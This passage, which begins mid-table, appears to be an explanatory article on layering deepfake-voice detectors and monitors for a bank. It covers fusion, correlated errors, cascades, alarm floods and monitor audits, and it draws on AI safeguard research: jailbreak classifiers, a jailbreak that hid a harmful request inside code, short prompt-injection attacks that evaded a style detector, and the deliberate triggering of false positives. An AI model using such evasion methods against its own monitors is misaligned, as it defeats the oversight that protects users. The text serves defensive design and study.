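| Run the monitor only on accepted calls, reject if it objects | 3.9% | 6.9% | None | Both models in turn |
| Reject only if both object | 45.1% | 0.1% | None | The slower model |
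| Agent decides if exactly one objects | 12.1% | 0.8% | 6.8% | Minutes for reviewed calls |
| Agent decides if only the monitor objects | 5.1% | 2.5% | 4.9% | Minutes for reviewed calls |

The second and third rules give the same results, because under both a call gets through only if both models accept it. Running the monitor only on calls the detector accepts saves little computing at a bank, where the detector rejects few calls. This approach also misses attacks that make a real customer seem fake, as does the explanation-map system for deepfakes.

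Sending every disagreement between the detector and the monitor to an agent lets through three times as many attacks as rejecting every call that either model flags, because the agent sometimes accepts a clone that the detector had caught. Many of these disagreements are not real conflicts, since the monitor is not meant to flag an unaltered clone. The agent's time is better spent on calls that the detector accepts but the monitor flags.

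Agents may also be less accurate than the models. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) asked people and a machine to judge recordings of speakers doing short vocal tasks, half of them deepfakes. People were right 72.6% of the time and the machine 87.7%. When people saw the machine's verdict before giving a final answer, their accuracy rose to 79.4%. Seeing the verdict led them to correct 45.4% of their mistakes when the machine was right, but also to abandon 29.8% of their correct answers when it was wrong. Letting the machine overrule people when it was more confident raised accuracy to 84.5%, still below the machine alone. A bank may still want a person to make the final decision, for example so that they can explain it to the customer.

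Adding a second test can increase the total number of errors. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* considers a strong test that is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a weak one that is wrong once in 100. With 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. If users have to pass both tests, the pair makes 1,100 errors, accepting 1 impostor and rejecting 1,099 genuine users.

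The remedy is to make the weaker test more lenient, so that it rejects very few genuine users. Daugman puts the limit at twice the stronger test's error rate, but his formulas imply about half that limit. The weaker test can stop at most the 100 impostors that the stronger test accepts, so it helps only if it adds fewer than about 100 false rejections, or 1 in 1,000. For a bank that receives few attacks, the limit is even stricter unless each theft costs far more than a rejected customer.

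### Adding up the scores

The bank can also combine the scores before anyone sets a threshold:

fused score = w · detector's suspicion + (1 − w) · monitor's suspicion

The two scores have to be on a common scale before they can be combined. In a 1998 comparison that NIST cites, adding the probabilities from face and voice recognisers worked better than multiplying them, taking the highest or lowest, or using a majority vote. That test had only 37 subjects and included no attacks on the recognisers.

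In this invented example, w is 0.5. Each model objects above 2, and the fused score triggers a rejection above 1.5.

| Call | Detector's suspicion | Monitor's suspicion | Reject if either objects | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with faint traces of tampering | 1.8 | 1.7 | Accept | 1.75, reject |
| Customer on a noisy line | −1.0 | 2.2 | Reject | 0.60, accept |
| Clone attacked until the detector is very confident | −6.0 | 4.0 | Reject | −1.00, accept |

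Fusion classifies the first two calls correctly but misses the third, which is the kind of call the bank bought the monitor to catch. The attack makes the detector's score so low that it cancels out the monitor's alarm. One fix is to limit how much the detector can lower the total. If the bank treats every detector score below −0.5 as −0.5, the third call's fused score becomes 1.75 and the bank rejects it, while the customer on the noisy line still gets through.

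### When both models miss the same attacks

The 3.9% in the first table is 0.10 × 0.39, which assumes that the monitor is as good at catching the attacks that fooled the detector as it is at catching any others. If the two models' misses have a correlation of ρ, the share of attacks that both miss is:

0.039 + ρ · √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.39 × 0.61) = 0.039 + 0.146ρ

| Correlation of misses | Both models miss | Share of the detector's misses that the monitor catches |
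|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 6.8% | 32% |
| 0.42 | 10% | 0% |

With these miss rates, the highest possible correlation is 0.42, and at that level the monitor catches nothing that the detector missed. Because 0.42 sounds moderate, the bank should measure the last column directly rather than judge the monitor by the correlation. Overlap in false alarms, however, helps. If the monitor flagged every customer the detector rejected, the pair would reject 5% of customers instead of 6.9%.

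Large studies of shared errors mostly concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. This suggests that if a bank buys the two best models on the market, their errors may overlap more than it expects.

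Voting does not fix errors that the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but the wrong ones tended to agree with one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. None of these models was under attack, and a joint attack could increase the overlap in their errors.

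### What makes errors less alike

Changing only the architecture may not help much. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), two neural networks trained on the same housing data made strongly correlated errors, and models that used similar input variables also made similar errors.

Combining models that use different evidence is more promising. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the AI developer Anthropic on classifiers that watch a language model for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful information past its safeguards. Two of the classifiers were separate language models that read the conversation. The third was a probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the larger separate classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's.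 Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller one. The team chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which makes every combination look better than it is, but equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) gives a smaller example from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. One detector looks for sudden changes in writing style and ignores very short texts. Twenty attacks short enough to exploit this cut its detection rate from 100% to zero, but the full set of detectors caught all of them. Without a classifier that judges meaning, the set caught 14. Because the attacks were aimed at only one detector, the result does not show that the set would withstand an attack aimed at every detector.

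For a bank, the most independent evidence probably comes from outside the audio, such as the phone's sensors, the account's history or a code stored on the customer's device. Background noise can cause errors in two models that process the same call, but it does not affect the record of which account will receive the money.

### Cascades

A cascade saves computing by running a lightweight model on every input and a more compute-intensive one only on inputs that look suspicious. The first stage can raise many false alarms without bothering customers because it passes suspicious inputs to the second stage instead of rejecting them. But it must miss very few attacks, since the second stage never receives the inputs that the first stage clears.

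Suppose the first model uses 1 unit of compute per call and the second uses 20. The first sends 10% of calls to the second, including 98% of all attacks, and the second catches 90% of the attacks it receives. The cascade then catches 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% of attacks and uses an average of 1 + 0.10 × 20 = 3 units per call. Running the second model on every call would catch 90% of attacks but use 20 units per call.

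Anthropic built two such systems. In the first, a small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% to one roughly three times as expensive. This cost 5.4 times less than the team's earlier single classifier, but a newer and more efficient second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The final version uses the probe as its first stage, which costs almost nothing because the guarded model computes the activations anyway. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines the two scores:

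final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

The system that Cunningham and colleagues call their most robust used about one-fortieth of the single classifier's compute and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Its rate was 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, against 0.009 for the first cascade, but those rates come from one vulnerability and five, so the difference could easily be chance.

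A staged system for detecting fake speech gives less impressive results. In September, Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, used a language model to choose which detectors to run on a clip and in what order. A second program kept distorting the clips in whatever ways caused the most mistakes. The resulting workflow has four stages and can stop early when it is confident:

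| Stage | Tools | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File data and a simple detector | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Detectors that read the sound's frequencies | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Detectors that also follow changes over time, including AASIST | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 4 | Large pretrained speech networks | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The fourth stage accounts for most of the workflow's accuracy, and adding stage 1 to stage 2 lowered accuracy. Swapping the first and third stages reduced accuracy to 0.84. The gain from 0.92 to 0.95 is hard to interpret because the full workflow scored only 0.91 in the paper's main comparison, which covers the same kinds of distortion. On undistorted speech from eight other collections, two single detectors averaged 0.97 and the workflow averaged 0.95.

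Li, Chen and Wei also acknowledge that their workflow needs somewhat more computing than a single model, so it does not yet show that a cascade saves computing for speech. The distortions were ordinary, such as compression and pitch changes. An attacker who knew the workflow could try to get a confident "genuine" verdict at an early stage, so that the clip never reached the large networks.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

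*Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) lists three responses to a suspected voice clone during a call: ask for more verification, move to a safer channel or bring in a human reviewer. The bank can also block the call, delay the payment or only record the alarm.

Blocking a call stops the theft immediately, but every false alarm turns a customer away. Blocking also lets an attacker learn which recordings failed, which proved useful in the attacks on query-log monitors. The agent can instead finish the call normally, hold the transfer and phone the customer back on a stored number. This reveals less, because the fraudster finds out hours later that the transfer failed and may not know which check stopped it.

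*Locks and Alarms*, a textbook chapter on physical security, describes a similar difference in car theft. Visible alarms may only send thieves to the neighbours, while a hidden radio tag called Lojack helps police catch them. A driver paid about $100 a year for the tag, and the resulting drop in crime saved other people about $1,500. A bank that quietly traces the account due to receive the money may likewise protect more than one customer.

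Silent logging reveals nothing to the attacker, but it doesn't protect anyone during the call. It is most useful for testing a new monitor. Anthropic ran its final system this way on live traffic for a month to measure how often it would refuse requests.

Asking a caller for fresh evidence is a compromise between blocking them and trusting them. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed giving callers tasks that are easy for people but hard for voice-cloning software. Mittal and colleagues tested 20 such tasks on 100 speakers, using software to score how well each recording matched the task. The scores separated real voices from clones with an AUROC of 0.56 on ordinary speech and an average of 0.89 on the ten best tasks, which included whispering and speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth. A task takes about six seconds. If the monitor raised 5,000 false alarms a day, the tasks would take a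 little over eight hours, while a five-minute review of each call would take more than 400 hours.

Tasks can stop working when the cloning software improves. Six of the nine from the 2023 proposal were ineffective against the newer voice converter that Mittal and colleagues used. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on video calls. The team recorded 108 sessions in which six people either appeared as themselves or used one of two live face-swapping programs. A deepfake detector had an AUROC of 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the team averaged its scores over several random gestures. But against one of the programs, the AUROC fell from 0.910 when people held still to 0.840 when they covered part of their face. That program was running with an option that keeps hands and other objects in front of the swapped face, but the team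 did not test it with the option turned off.

Some of the overall gain may also come from using more video, because the team compared one two-second still segment with at least five gestures. A longer still segment would have been a fairer control. The full system wrongly rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. At that rate, a bank that challenged only the 5% of customers its monitor flagged would wrongly reject about 0.6% of all customers.

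Fresh evidence can be independent of how the caller sounds or looks. *CallShield* (2026) describes a system where the two ends of a call share a secret key. One end sends a random number, and the other uses the key to compute a reply, which it hides in the audio. Even a perfect clone of the customer's voice fails without the key, and a recorded reply fails because the number is new each time. The bank would have to set this up with customers in advance, and a thief who controlled a customer's phone might be able to use the key.

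### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can also use the monitor against the bank. *Locks and Alarms* describes a thief who sets off a gallery's alarm on a stormy night and hides. The guards find nothing, so when the alarm goes off again half an hour later, they stay inside and the thief takes the painting. The same chapter reports that radar operators perform worse once more than about 15% of alarms are false, and that many police forces stop responding to a site after three to five false alarms in a year. At a bank where only one alarm in hundreds is real, agents may start ignoring alarms even if no attacker deliberately triggers false ones.

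Security researchers have studied several versions of this tactic. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "Nuisance" attacker who triggers alarms until administrators ignore them or switch them off. *RADAMS* (2021) examines feints that use up human operators' attention. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can make a language model's safeguards block legitimate users by triggering false positives.

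If agents can review 6,000 alarms a day and the monitor normally raises 5,000, a fraudster who triggers 2,000 more with noisy automated calls leaves 1,000 unreviewed. If the agents pick alarms at random, they miss one real attack in seven. Raising the monitor's threshold would shorten the queue but let more attacks through, which may be what the fraudster wants.

The bank can instead rank alarms by what the caller is trying to do. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) proposes dropping alerts during a flood while keeping those that fit a plausible plan of attack. *APHRODITE* similarly confirms an alarm about a network service's input only if the service's output is also unusual. The bank could review flagged calls only when they lead to an unusual transfer. Each of the 2,000 nuisance calls would then reach an agent only if it also passed the bank's other security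 checks and requested a payment.

### Checking the monitor

A monitor can fail without anyone noticing, since a broken monitor and a quiet day both produce few alarms. The bank can check the monitor without relying on another model by testing it on calls whose correct label is already known. A third model could also check the monitor, but it would need checking too and may share the monitor's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. An attacker who knows about the third model can also try to fool all three.

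The bank can create such calls by playing its own attacked clips down the phone line. If the monitor normally catches 61 of 100 planted clips and one day catches only 45, the drop is more than three standard deviations and probably not due to chance. Burglar alarms use the same idea. The alarm company sends random encrypted challenges that the unit has to answer. Planted clips should go through the same line and software as real calls, and whoever makes them should change them often, or the bank may tune its monitor to those particular clips.

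Decoys can supply labelled attacks from real fraudsters. Munirathinam's software includes fake tools that no honest user has a reason to request, though the paper has not yet measured how well they work. A bank could create accounts that belong to nobody, so any caller who tries to take money from one is a fraudster. It could then check whether the monitor had flagged the call.

Drift checks, which watch for changes in the alarm rate, require much less work. They quickly reveal when a new phone codec makes thousands of customers look suspicious, but they are nearly useless for noticing that the monitor has stopped catching attacks. With 10 attacks and about 5,000 false alarms in 100,000 calls a day, a monitor that went from catching about six attacks to catching none would raise only about six fewer alarms, while the daily total normally varies by about 70.

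These checks matter most if the monitor keeps learning from new calls, because an attacker can feed it misleading ones. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) suggests stopping the updates when the false-alarm rate exceeds a set threshold. It shows that, for one simple type of detector, this limits how far an attacker can shift what the detector classifies as normal.

Human audits are better at explaining false alarms than at finding missed attacks. If 4 of the day's 100,000 calls are missed attacks, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including one. Auditors will learn more from calls that customers later report as fraud. Auditors should also check who can change the monitor's threshold or turn it off. *Locks and Alarms* notes that high-value sites require two people for alarm maintenance, because criminals can bribe or threaten one.

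Periodic red-teaming, in which the bank pays people to break the system, is the only one of these checks designed to find new kinds of attack. Anthropic's testers found that the old input classifier missed a harmful request when an attacker scattered it through computer code and had the model reassemble it. The team then switched to a classifier that checks the model's answer together with the request.

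A monitor may still be vulnerable after a red team fails to break it. In Anthropic's bounty programme, no participant found a jailbreak that got past the first two-stage cascade and drew answers to all the target questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the same cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bank should therefore record how long its testers worked, what tools they used and what they knew about the monitor, and repeat the test whenever cloning software or the monitor changes.
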